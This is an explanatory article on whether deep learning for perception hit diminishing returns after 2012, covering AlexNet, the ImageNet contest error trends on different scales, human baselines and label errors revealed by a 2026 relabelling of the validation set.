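# Diminishing returns in deep learning after 2012: which perception tasks improved and which stalled

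## What happened in 2012, and how is progress in perception measured?

Machine perception is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that turns raw signals, such as photographs, recorded speech or the picture on a game screen, into something a program can use, like the name of an object, a line of text or a choice of move. Since about 2012 its main method has been deep learning, which passes a signal through many layers of simple calculations and adjusts those calculations automatically from examples. Error rates on several standard tests fell quickly at first. On some of them the yearly gains then shrank, and observers began to ask whether deep learning had reached diminishing returns, meaning that each additional unit of data, computing power or research effort produced less improvement than the one before.

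Most histories start in the autumn of 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) by a wide margin. This image recognition contest was held yearly from 2010 to 2017. According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University began collecting the images for ImageNet in 2006, hoping to cover every noun in English, and paid online workers to label pictures from the web. The contest used a subset now known as ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, by the contest's organisers Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), compares this with PASCAL VOC, an older contest that had 20 categories and under 20,000 images in 2010.

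### Recognition with hand-designed features

A computer receives a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. Those numbers are a poor guide to what the picture shows. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning for *Nature*, give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks much like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have almost no pixel values in common, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same snow may match closely. A recogniser has to detect the small differences between the two animals despite much larger differences in pose and background.

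Before 2012 engineers handled this by hand. They designed "features", which are measurements that change little when an object moves or the light shifts, and fed them to a simple classifier. The University of Oxford's 2012 entry is typical. Its program took small patches of several sizes from all over the image and described each patch in two ways. One description used SIFT, a standard method that records how sharply brightness changes in each direction, and the other summarised colour. A statistical model of typical patches then condensed each set of descriptions into a list of about 135,000 numbers, called a Fisher vector. For each of the 1,000 categories, a linear classifier multiplied every number in the lists by a weight and added up the results. The categories with the highest totals became the program's guesses. Nearly all the learning from labelled examples took place in this last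 step, as people had decided how the other steps would work in advance.

Many in the field thought this division of labour unavoidable. In the prologue to a reprint of their contest paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall that a leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks and so, in the reviewers' view, gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The three won the argument and are hardly neutral witnesses, but the 2012 entries support their account. All five rivals in the classification task used hand-designed features and a shallow classifier.

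### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional network replaces the hand-designed stages with layers learned in training. It applies the same small learned filters across an image, layer after layer. The Toronto network, later named AlexNet after its main programmer, Alex Krizhevsky, is a convenient example because *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, gives its dimensions in full.

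The input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer has 96 filters, each a block of 11 by 11 by 3 weights, or 363 in all. The program places a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, so the sums form a map of where that pattern occurs. The 96 filters produce 96 maps.

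Two simpler operations follow. The first, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), sets every negative sum to zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and the extra layers would add nothing. The second, max pooling, keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood of a map. This shrinks the maps and keeps the output almost the same when a pattern shifts by a pixel or two.

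The next layer applies its own filters to the stack of maps instead of the pixels, so it can respond to combinations such as one edge above another or a colour beside a texture. The network has five such layers, followed by three "fully connected" layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer below. The last layer produces 1,000 scores, one per category. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

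Reusing each filter across the whole image greatly reduces the number of weights. The first layer needs about 35,000, but it would need about 44 billion if each of its roughly 290,000 outputs had a separate weight for every pixel value. Reusing filters this way assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one part of a picture is worth detecting in any other.

The weights start as small random numbers, so the network's first guesses are no better than chance. To train it, the program runs a batch of 128 labelled images through the network and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right label. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule of calculus from the last layer back to the first to find how much a tiny change in each weight would change the penalty.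 The program moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. AlexNet's training went through 1.2 million images about 90 times, making some 840,000 of these adjustments.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, looked at the features a network learns from such training without an engineer specifying them. They built a close copy of AlexNet and traced strong responses in each layer back to the pixels that had caused them. The second layer responded to corners and to edges with a particular colour, the third to textures such as mesh and printed text, the fourth to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards. They also slid a grey square across test images and watched the output. When the square hid the face of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network's top answer changed from "pomeranian"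 to "tennis ball", so it was using the dog itself and not merely the setting. One fifth-layer map, however, responded to the grass behind the subjects.

### The contest result, and its two error rates

AlexNet had eight layers with adjustable weights, five convolutional and three fully connected. Most of its about 60 million weights were in the first fully connected layer. Krizhevsky trained it on two Nvidia GTX 580s, consumer gaming graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network was too big for one card, so he put half on each and let the halves exchange results only at certain layers. Each training run took five to six days. Hsu reports that Krizhevsky kept the computer in his bedroom at his parents' house and spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on it.

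The contest ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of images whose official label was missing from a system's five guesses. The leading results of the first three years were as follows.

| Year | Entry | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (winner) | hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE (winner) | hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | ISI (runner-up) | hand-designed features | 26.2% |
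| 2012 | SuperVision (winner), supplied data only | five convolutional networks | 16.4% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (winner), with extra data | seven convolutional networks | 15.3% |

The official ImageNet results list two entries from the Toronto team, SuperVision, and writers quote the error rates of both as "AlexNet's result". Both rates are correct. The first entry, with an error of 16.4%, used only the supplied training images. It averaged the probabilities from five networks of the kind described above, one of which alone had an error of 18.2%. The second entry, with an error of 15.3%, added two more networks that had first trained on about 15 million images in 22,000 categories from a further release of the collection. The contest paper gives 15.3% in its abstract, while Zeiler and Fergus quote 16.4%. The 16.4% figure is better for comparing methods because it involved no extra data. The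 winner made 37% fewer errors than the runner-up by that figure and 42% fewer by the 15.3% figure, which is the source of the common phrase "almost halved".

The lead did not depend on a few easy categories. A later analysis by ImageNet found SuperVision ahead of the runner-up on nearly all of the 1,000. The hand-designed systems, meanwhile, had bunched together. The three best of 2012 finished within one percentage point of each other, and none of them beat the winner of 2011. (The comparison across years is loose, because the organisers replaced 90 of the categories in 2012.)

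The size of this jump depends on the scale. A fall from 26% to 16% and a fall from 12% to 2% are equal in percentage points, but the second removes five errors in six. Analysts therefore often use log error, the logarithm of the error rate, on which each halving is an equal step. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, by AI Impacts, a research group that collects cases of sudden technical progress, measured the 16.4% result on three scales. At the pace of the two previous contests, the jump equalled three years of progress in raw error, four in log error and six in the reciprocal of the error. AI Impacts acknowledges that two contests make a very short trend, so the exact figures are not very reliable. The twofold difference between them is more informative, because all three describe the same result.

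### Old parts and new ones

Very little in AlexNet was new in principle. Several groups had independently discovered backpropagation in the 1970s and 1980s. Convolutional networks date from the same period, and LeCun and colleagues note that by the late 1990s a system built on one was reading more than a tenth of the cheques in the United States. Researchers had already enlarged training sets with altered copies of images and used ReLUs in earlier networks. Krizhevsky was also not the first to train a convolutional network on graphics processors. Dan Cireşan and others in Switzerland had done so with DanNet, which won four image recognition contests between May 2011 and September 2012. Those contests used smaller image collections, and according to Hsu they did not change the field.

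Dropout, then a recent technique from the same Toronto group, switches off a random half of the units in a layer at each training step, so that no unit can rely on the presence of particular others. It was meant to prevent overfitting, in which a network fits its training images so closely that it does badly on unfamiliar ones. Overfitting was a real risk with 60 million weights and 1.2 million images. Krizhevsky and colleagues found substantial overfitting when they trained without dropout, and also when they trained without random crops and mirror images, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, though the copies were very similar.

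The network was also new in its size. The winners described it as one of the largest of its kind to date, and the data and hardware it needed were recent. ImageNet was complete in 2009, and Nvidia had released CUDA, its system for general-purpose programming of graphics processors, in 2007. The team's measurements suggest that size mattered more than any single refinement. Spreading a larger network over two graphics cards lowered top-5 error by 1.2 points compared with a network about half as wide on one card. Balancing the outputs of neighbouring filters lowered it by another 1.2 points, and overlapping the pooling regions by 0.3. Each of these gains is far smaller than the ten-point gap to the runner-up. ReLUs helped mainly by saving time. In a trial on a smaller image set, a network with ReLUs reached a given training error six times faster than one with the traditional curved function.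 The team wrote that experiments with networks this large would not have been possible without that speed.

Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (GPUs are graphics processors). But their own results suggested that much more data might bring only a modest gain. A single network that first trained on the 15 million extra images had an error rate of 16.6%, against 18.2% for one trained only on the contest's 1.2 million. With about twelve times as many images, the network made roughly one-eleventh fewer errors. The comparison is not clean, because the network with more data also had an additional layer and most of the added categories were not in the contest.

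### Speech and games followed their own timetables

Deep learning improved speech recognition before the 2012 ImageNet result, although popular accounts often describe its spread through every kind of perception as coming afterward. The Toronto group's early successes with graphics processors were in speech recognition, and LeCun and colleagues date the first record in speech to 2009, on a test with a small vocabulary. The error rate on ordinary telephone conversation fell sharply in 2011, and by 2012 later versions of these systems were running on Android phones.

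The speech networks also had a different design from AlexNet. They were deep, but their layers were fully connected, with no filters sliding across an image. They took in a short stretch of sound, reduced to a few coefficients, and output probabilities for the fragment of speech at its centre. The early versions were first pre-trained, meaning that each layer learned to reconstruct its input without labels, a stage that AlexNet did not use.

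In 2013, the London company DeepMind trained a convolutional network to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. The network used familiar filters but learned from the game score instead of labelled examples. The three fields therefore share a general approach, learning in many layers on fast hardware, more than a single invention. They started from different levels of error and faced different obstacles, so a slowdown in one need not mean a slowdown in the others.

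### How researchers score perception systems

Each field has its own yardstick, and some of them have a floor or ceiling built in.

**Top-1 and top-5 error** measure mistakes in image classification. Top-1 error is the share of images whose given label is not the system's first guess, and top-5 error is the share whose given label is not among its first five guesses. A single AlexNet had a top-1 error of 40.7% and a top-5 error of 18.2% on validation images. Five random guesses would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

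Systems are allowed five guesses because each image has only one official label. Labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much. Russakovsky and colleagues describe a picture that contains a strawberry and an apple but is labelled only "strawberry". A system that answers "apple" is right about the picture, but a top-1 score counts the answer as wrong. With five guesses, the system can name both fruits. In the early contests the organisers also computed top-1 error and a third measure that penalised confusing a dog with a ship more than confusing two breeds of dog. All three measures ranked the entrants in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5.

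Even with five guesses, the task is hard for people who do not know the categories. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five people got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. They were the researchers and a few friends, who worked for as long as their patience lasted, so the scores are only a rough guide to untrained performance.

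**Word error rate** is the measure for speech. The scorer aligns the system's transcript with a human reference transcript, counts the wrong, missing and added words, and divides the total by the number of words in the reference. If a transcript has 5 wrong, 3 missing and 2 added words against a 100-word reference, the rate is 10%. Because added words count, a very bad transcript can score above 100%. Confusing "a" with "the" counts as much as getting a name wrong or leaving out "not".

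**Human-normalised score** makes results comparable across video games with different point systems. It sets random play at 0% and a chosen human player at 100%. The formula subtracts the random score from the system's score, then divides by the gap between the human and random scores. If random play earns 200 points, the human 1,200 and the system 700, the system's normalised score is 50%. The scale has no upper limit, and scores on it depend on how good the chosen human was.

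**Elo rating**, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, measures strength in games between opponents. A given difference in rating always corresponds to the same odds of winning, and on the usual scale a 400-point difference means odds of 10 to 1. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%, with a draw counting as half a win. A rating describes a player only in relation to the others in the pool. It has no maximum, so it can keep rising long after passing the best human, whereas an error rate has to level off somewhere above zero.

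### Saturated tests and stalled tasks

Any of the error measures can stop falling for two different reasons. The test may be saturated, meaning that scores are so close to its usable maximum that it no longer separates systems, which may still be improving in ways it doesn't measure. Or the task may have stalled, meaning that real errors remain common but have stopped falling, either because the method has reached a limit or because further gains have become too expensive.

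The highest meaningful score is often below 100% because tests contain label errors, where the official answer is wrong and a correct response counts as a mistake. If 5 labels in every 100 are wrong, a flawless system would show an error rate of about 5%. If another system improves from misjudging 4 images in 100 to misjudging 2, its true error halves, but its measured error falls only from about 9% to about 7%. Ambiguous pictures have a similar effect. Krizhevsky and colleagues noticed some test images in which it was unclear which object the photographer had meant to show.

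Suppose instead that a speech recogniser's word error rate on recordings of noisy meetings stays at 30% for years, while people listening to the same recordings agree on nearly every word. The reference transcripts are reliable, and the error rate could fall well below 30%. This task has stalled, although its curve may be no flatter than the one in the previous example.

The curve alone therefore cannot show which case applies. Researchers have to check the remaining mistakes by hand and count how many are the system's and how many are the test's, or collect new examples with more careful labels and run the same systems again. Both conditions can also occur together. Systems may score near the maximum on a test made of clear, well-framed photographs but still make frequent errors when recognising objects in the pictures people actually take, because the test was not designed to detect those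 errors.

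## Does a flattening accuracy curve mean that progress has slowed?

An accuracy curve can flatten even when progress hasn't slowed, because accuracy cannot pass 100%. A system that keeps improving must eventually gain fewer points a year. Suppose a program halves its error every year, starting from 16%. Its accuracy rises from 84% to 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. The yearly gains shrink from 8 points to 4, 2 and 1, so progress appears to slow, although the program removes half of its remaining mistakes every year.

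Whether progress has slowed depends on the scale used to measure it. After 2015, the ImageNet contest winners' yearly gains fell sharply in percentage points and by about half when measured by the logarithm of the error rate. Measured by the reciprocal of the error rate, they did not fall at all.

### The winning entries from 2010 to 2017

The scores below come from ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) and the matching official pages for 2010, 2012, 2014, 2015, 2016 and 2017. The 2011 score comes from Russakovsky and colleagues. All the scores are for entries that used only the supplied training images.

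The table measures each year's gain in three ways. The first is the fall in error in percentage points. The second is the number of times the error halved, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the old error to the new one. The third uses the average number of images per mistake, which is 1 divided by the error.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in points | Halvings | Images per mistake | Gain in images per mistake |
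|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC-UIUC | 28.19% | – | – | 3.5 | – |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.13 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.42% | 9.4 | 0.65 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.74% | 4.7 | 0.48 | 8.5 | 2.4 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.66% | 5.1 | 0.82 | 15.0 | 6.5 |
| 2015 | MSRA (ResNet) | 3.57% | 3.1 | 0.90 | 28.0 | 13.0 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 0.6 | 0.25 | 33.4 | 5.4 |
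| 2017 | WMW (SENet) | 2.25% | 0.7 | 0.41 | 44.4 | 11.0 |

In 2015, a Microsoft team won with a very deep convolutional network called ResNet, which cut the error from 6.66% to 3.57%. This drop of 3.1 percentage points nearly halved the error (a factor of 1.87, or 0.90 halvings). The previous winner had made one mistake in every 15 images, and ResNet made one in every 28.

Results from 2012 on are comparable with one another. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the data did not change between 2012 and 2014, and *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, the organisers' closing slides by Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), still lists the 2012 total of 1,431,167 images. Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable because the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011. They had added a task that required systems to locate the object, so they dropped categories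 such as "New Zealand beach".

Chance explains little of the yearly changes. Russakovsky and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of the test images and rescored each entry on them. The 2014 winner's error stayed between 6.40% and 6.92% in 99.9% of the samples. With 100,000 test images and an error near 3%, the corresponding margin is roughly 0.2 percentage points either way, so even the small improvements of 2016 and 2017 were real.

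### Did the pace hold after 2015?

One way to compare the scales is to predict the 2017 error by extending the average pace from 2012 to 2015 over two more contests.

| Scale | Average yearly gain, 2012–2015 | Average yearly gain, 2015–2017 | Error predicted for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 4.3 | 0.7 | below zero |
| Halvings (log error) | 0.73 | 0.33 | 1.3% |
| Images per mistake (reciprocal) | 7.3 | 8.2 | 2.3% |

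The actual error in 2017 was 2.25%. A slowdown in percentage points was inevitable, because at 4.3 points a year ResNet's remaining 3.57% error would have reached zero in ten months. The slowdown is therefore not evidence about the state of research.

Log error has no lower limit, yet the pace of improvement on that scale still fell by 55%. The organisers measured progress by relative cuts in error, which are equivalent to changes in log error. Based on unrounded scores, these cuts were 43% in 2014 and 46% in 2015, then 16% and 25% in the last two years on the chart by Park and colleagues. The chart lists the last two as 16.7% and 23.3%, which match its rounded error rates.

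Neither the contest's uneven schedule nor a drop in participation fully explains this slowdown. ImageNet (2016) announced that year's results on 26 September, and ImageNet's *beyond ilsvrc* (2017) dates the next results to 17 July, less than ten months later. Adjusting for the shorter gap raises the last step from 0.41 halvings to about 0.5 a year, still below 0.73. The pace also dropped before participation did. The contest received its most entries, 172, in 2016, but produced its smallest relative gain since 2011. Entries fell to 115 only in 2017.

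The 2016 results were also unusually close, with the top three teams finishing within 51 images of one another out of 100,000. Results for hand-designed systems were similarly close in 2012, just before a different method overtook them. Such close results could mean that a method is near its limit, but they would also appear if the test had little room left to show improvement.

The ImageNet contest ended in 2017, so the evidence for a slowdown comes from only two year-to-year changes. The slowdown is easy to miss in shorter histories. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, lists the winning errors for 2010, 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2017 and describes the contest's job as essentially done by 2017. Leaving out 2016 hides the weakest year of the deep learning period within a respectable-looking drop from 3.57% to 2.25%.

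### A claim of slowdown, and its withdrawal

In January 2017 the writer Sarah Constantin surveyed AI performance trends in chess, Go, Atari games, images, speech and language on the blog srconstantin. She wrote that performance on images had improved dramatically from 2012 and then levelled off, and suggested that accuracy might follow an S-shaped curve. Her second example was MNIST, an old test of handwritten digits. The best error rate was 0.7% to 0.8% in 1998, and fell to 0.4% within five years, 0.39% within ten, 0.23% within fifteen and 0.21% within twenty. She concluded that results on both tests might be approaching the limits of deep learning, which could easily lie around human level.

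Readers objected to the scale, and Constantin added a note at the top withdrawing the claim about image recognition. Constantin explained that raw scores have to improve more slowly as they approach 100%, and that on a log scale ImageNet performance had risen roughly in a straight line from 2010 to 2016, with a break in 2012.

Constantin's February 2017 follow-up extended the check to six image recognition datasets. It used a crowdsourced list of published results to plot the negative logarithm of the error against time, so better systems appear higher. An error that shrinks by a constant percentage each year gives a straight line. Every dataset except possibly MNIST had a rising trend, and some trends were clearly linear. Constantin inferred that extra computing power was also bringing steady returns, though the charts included no measurements of computing power.

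The correction was right that a flattening accuracy curve could not support the original claim, because steady proportional improvement produces the same shape. But the contest scores are less regular than "roughly linear" suggests. A straight line on the log scale from 2010 to 2016 would need 0.54 halvings of the error rate a year. The actual yearly figures were 0.13, 0.65, 0.48, 0.82, 0.90 and 0.25. The total rises fairly steadily when plotted, but the 2016 gain, the latest available to Constantin, was the smallest since AlexNet on the log scale too. One weak year was too little to establish a slowdown in January 2017, but the gain in the 2017 contest was also below average.

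On MNIST, by contrast, progress slowed even when measured in halvings of the error rate. Starting from an error rate of 0.75%, researchers achieved about 0.9 halvings in the first five years and about 0.9 more in the following fifteen. The test set has 10,000 digits, so the final error rate of 0.21% is 21 mistakes, and the last improvement in the survey's list amounts to two digits. With so few mistakes left, a few illegible digits are enough to slow further improvement.

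### Was AlexNet a break in the trend?

The choice of scale also matters at the start of the record. AI Impacts checked whether AlexNet was a technological discontinuity, an event that delivers many years of progress at once. It made three estimates of the jump, equal to 3, 4 and 6 years of progress, all below the ten years it was testing for.

The table above reproduces those figures. The winning error fell 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011 and 9.4 points in 2012, or 3.9 times as much. At the 2011 pace, that is 3.9 years of progress in one year, or about 3 extra years. In log error the ratio is 0.65 to 0.13, or 5.1 before rounding, which gives about 4 extra years. In images per mistake the ratio is 6.7, which gives about 6. The ratios are larger on the log and reciprocal scales because each point counts for more when the error is lower, and AlexNet's gain came at lower error than the 2011 gain.

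All three results depend on the single step from 2010 to 2011, during which nearly a third of the categories changed. The same arithmetic on raw error would give 6.5 extra years if the 2011 winner had scored one point worse, and 1.5 if it had scored one point better. That range is wider than the gap between the scales. The analysis supports the modest conclusion that AlexNet was well ahead of a slow and poorly known trend.

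AlexNet's jump was small compared with the ten largest in the 2020 update of AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), each of which brought more than a century's worth of progress on at least one measure. The update also lists 53 smaller or less certain events. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the search began with around ninety suggested examples, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. Because the search was for dramatic cases, these counts are weak evidence of how common such jumps are.

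AlexNet's 2012 gain is still the largest of the series in percentage points, by a wide margin. But GoogLeNet's and ResNet's gains were both larger in log error, and every later winner gained more than AlexNet did in images per mistake. On those two scales, 2012 looks more like the first year of a faster pace that lasted until 2015 than a one-off leap.

### The case for each scale

Raw error is the right measure of an upgrade's practical value because it counts the mistakes people encounter. In a collection of 10,000 photographs, replacing the 2014 winner with ResNet would prevent about 309 mistakes, while replacing the 2016 winner with the 2017 winner would prevent about 74. Someone paying to correct each mistake would save about four times as much from the first upgrade, even if the relative improvements were equal. These figures use top-5 error, which is an imperfect guide because most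 products offer one answer, not five. But raw error is a poor measure of research progress because it has to fall more slowly as it approaches zero.

Another reason AI Impacts gives for preferring a different scale is that reducing the error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%. The distribution of mistakes supports this. Russakovsky and colleagues found that in 121 of the 1,000 categories, at least one entry from 2012 to 2014 made no mistakes. In the hardest category, the best entry scored 59%. Hooks, water bottles, velvet and restaurants were among the difficult categories. Later systems could not improve on the categories that already had perfect scores, so their gains had to come from the harder ones.

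**Log error** suits a task whose error can in principle fall to zero. A straight line on this scale means that researchers are removing a constant share of the remaining mistakes each year. Constantin compared it with the Elo rating in chess. The exact counterpart of Elo would be the logarithm of the odds of error (the error rate divided by the success rate), but the two measures are nearly equal once errors are rare. From 2015 to 2017, the contest winners' error rate fell by 0.66 halvings and their odds of error by 0.68. More importantly, the official answer for a photograph can be wrong, unlike the result of a chess game.

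**The reciprocal**, images per mistake, suits cases where a single failure is serious and the question is how long a system can run without one. It is also the least demanding test of steady progress. If images per mistake rise by a constant amount each year, each halving of the error takes twice as long as the last, which amounts to sharply diminishing returns on the log scale. At the 2015–2017 pace of 8.2 a year, halving the 2017 error would have taken more than five years, whereas GoogLeNet and ResNet had each nearly halved the error in one year. The reciprocal did predict the 2017 score best, but a pace fitted to three contests and checked against one result could match by luck.

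Log error is the best default of the three for tracking research, as long as zero error is attainable. ImageNet contains label errors, which can keep measured error above zero, and log error then understates real improvement. Allowing five guesses reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, since one guess may happen to match a wrong label.

Even a small error floor changes how much progress in the contest appears to have slowed. If a perfect system would still score 1% top-5 error, a figure chosen only for illustration, then subtracting that one percentage point from every winner's error gives 0.86 halvings a year from 2012 to 2015 and 0.52 afterwards. That is a drop of 40%, compared with 55% when no floor is assumed. With a floor of 1.8%, the pace is about one halving a year in both periods, so there is no slowdown, but the 2017 winner would have had less than half a percentage point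 of removable error left.

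## Has image classification stalled, or has its main test worn out?

The error floors at the end of the last section were hypothetical, but *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., August 2026) measured one for top-1 error by relabelling all 50,000 ImageNet-1k validation images. It found that about 12% of the official labels were wrong. If the new labels are right, a system that never misread an image could score only about 88%, yet the best published scores had been near 91% for about four years. The test is therefore saturated, and its flat scores are poor evidence that image recognition has stalled.

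### Top-1 accuracy since 2012

Since the contest ended, researchers have mostly compared models by top-1 accuracy. They measure it on the validation images because the organisers never published the test labels. Each model in the table scored at or near the best of its time.

| Year | Model | Top-1 accuracy | Top-1 error | Halvings of error since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet (one network) | 59.3% | 40.7% | – |
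| 2015 | ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 19.4% | 1.07 |
| 2019 | EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 88.4% | 11.6% | 0.74 |
| 2022 | CoCa | 91.0% | 9.0% | 0.37 |
| 2023 | BASIC-L (Lion) | 91.1% | 8.9% | 0.02 |

Progress also slowed on the log scale, from 0.36 halvings a year up to 2015 to 0.19 between 2015 and 2019 and 0.12 between 2019 and 2022. AlexNet and ResNet learned only from the 1.2 million supplied images. The three later models also used hundreds of millions or billions of images from elsewhere, yet progress still slowed. The last improvement in the table is a tenth of a point, or 50 pictures.

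At least one paper, *OmniVec* (Srivastava and Sharma, 2023), reports a clearly higher score. It describes a network trained on photographs, video, sound, text, depth maps and 3D scans, all passed through the same central layers. The network scored 88.6% on ImageNet-1k before fine-tuning (a final round of training on individual tasks) and 92.4% after it. That would be about 650 more pictures classified correctly than BASIC-L, but the figure comes from one company, and most of the lead is due to fine-tuning.

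Models that anyone can download and rerun have not reached 91% on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues tested EVA-02, a 2023 model they chose as the strongest on the leaderboard of timm, a public library of vision networks. EVA-02 is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and learns how much each patch should draw on the others. It matched the official labels on 90.7% of the images, even with credit for naming an equivalent class. Some later work has aimed instead for general-purpose networks that need little adjustment for each task. Synced (2024) reports 89.5% for one of these, AIMv2-3B, with its main layers frozen, so that only a small added part learned the ImageNet classes. On this evidence, no model has clearly passed 91%, and the rest of this section gives reasons to doubt that a higher score would mean better recognition.

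### The 5.1% human error rate

The common claim that machines passed human accuracy on ImageNet in 2015 uses one person's top-5 error rate, 5.1%, as the human figure.

The contest's organisers built a web page that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each category. The first annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, choosing up to five categories for each. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had an error rate of 6.8% on the same images. A second annotator practised on only 100 images and got 12.0% of 258 test images wrong. Nearly half of those mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list.

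The annotator's 5.1% error was measured on 1,500 images, so chance alone gives it a margin of about 1.1 points either way. AI Impacts dates the crossing to 2015 because a single ResNet reached 4.5%, but that result is within the margin. The winning entry, which combined several ResNets, had an error of 3.57%, clearly lower than the annotator's.

The annotator's mistakes came mostly from gaps in knowledge. The organisers attributed 37% of them to fine distinctions, such as those between ImageNet's more than 120 dog breeds, and another 24% to not knowing that a category existed. Without those two groups, the annotator's error rate would have been about 2.0%, slightly below the last contest winner's 2.25%. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's mistakes, by contrast, involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and 13% involved photographs with colour filters. None of the annotator's mistakes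 were due to an object being small or thin, and only one involved a filtered image.

The two people also made different mistakes. At least one of them was right on all but 2.4% of the 204 images that both labelled. The 5.1% error rate is therefore a fair estimate of how one practised person copes with ImageNet's category list, not a limit on human vision. It also can't be compared with a top-1 score of 91%, because it allows five guesses.

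The organisers noticed wrong official labels on only about 5 of the 1,500 images, or 0.3%. The rate in the relabelling was 40 times as high. Most of the gap probably arises because one of five guesses can happen to match a wrong label and hide the error, and because people who can't tell two kinds of snake apart won't notice when a label names the wrong one.

### Where the wrong labels come from

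*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) traces many of the errors to how the dataset was built. Software collected pictures from the web for each category name, and paid workers then confirmed that the named object was present, without being shown the alternative categories. Tigers make up a significant part of the "tiger cat" class, which is meant for striped domestic cats. A worker who didn't know that ImageNet has a separate class for tigers could easily have accepted them.

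Some classes have few or no validation images of the thing they are named after. An expert examined four classes from the weasel family and found that only 1 of the 50 validation images labelled "black-footed ferret" showed one. Most of the others showed domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own. Every validation image in the "canoe" class shows a kayak. OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to written names, got 48% of these images right when the class was called "canoe" and 100% when Kisel and colleagues renamed it "kayak". Other classes overlap, such as "laptop" and "notebook", or "sunglasses" and "sunglass".

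Many of these mistakes occur in both the training and the validation images, so a network can learn them and score higher by repeating them. But duplicate images lower its score. Exact copies of 797 validation images appear in the training set, always under a different label, so a network that remembers the training label is marked wrong. Removing all exact duplicates raised the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, from 85.6% to 86.6%.

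### The relabelling of August 2026

Volkov and colleagues call their new labels ReImageNet. Seven annotators, trained by the team, worked through the 1,000 classes in 97 groups of related classes, so that nobody had to remember the whole list. They first studied each class's pictures and wrote down what the class contained in practice. They then drew a box around every object that stood out on first viewing and belonged to one of the 1,000 classes. They had initially tried to mark every visible object, but the result depended on how far each annotator zoomed in.

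Software suggested possible classes and boxes, which the annotators could accept or ignore. In a second pass, still under way at publication, they were rechecking the images against suggestions from multimodal models. In an earlier trial, the team's annotators had adopted GPT-4o's answer in about half the cases where it disagreed with them.

The old label was wrong for about 12% of the images, including the 3.8% that show no object from any ImageNet class. Several labels are valid for 33.3% of all images, compared with 11% to 21.6% in four earlier relabelling efforts. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), the same group's earlier, partial relabelling of 625 classes, put the share of images with no valid class at about 5%, but it left out most wildlife.

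The team then rescored ten models, three of which are in the table. DINOv3, a large network trained without labels, classifies a picture by finding the most similar labelled pictures. GPT-5.4, a multimodal model, answers in its own words, and a separate program matches each answer to the nearest class name. All rows exclude images with no valid class. In every row except the first, any valid label counts as correct.

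| Images | Number | EVA-02 | DINOv3 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, scored on the old labels | 48,114 | 91.3% | 86.5% | 72.5% |
| All, scored on the new labels | 48,114 | 91.4% | 87.7% | 77.6% |
| One valid class, old label right | 28,685 | 96.9% | 94.1% | 80.9% |
| One valid class, old label wrong | 2,763 | 35.6% | 35.9% | 46.1% |
| Several valid classes, old label among them | 15,279 | 96.7% | 90.3% | 80.6% |
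| Several valid classes, old label not among them | 1,387 | 29.8% | 30.1% | 40.2% |

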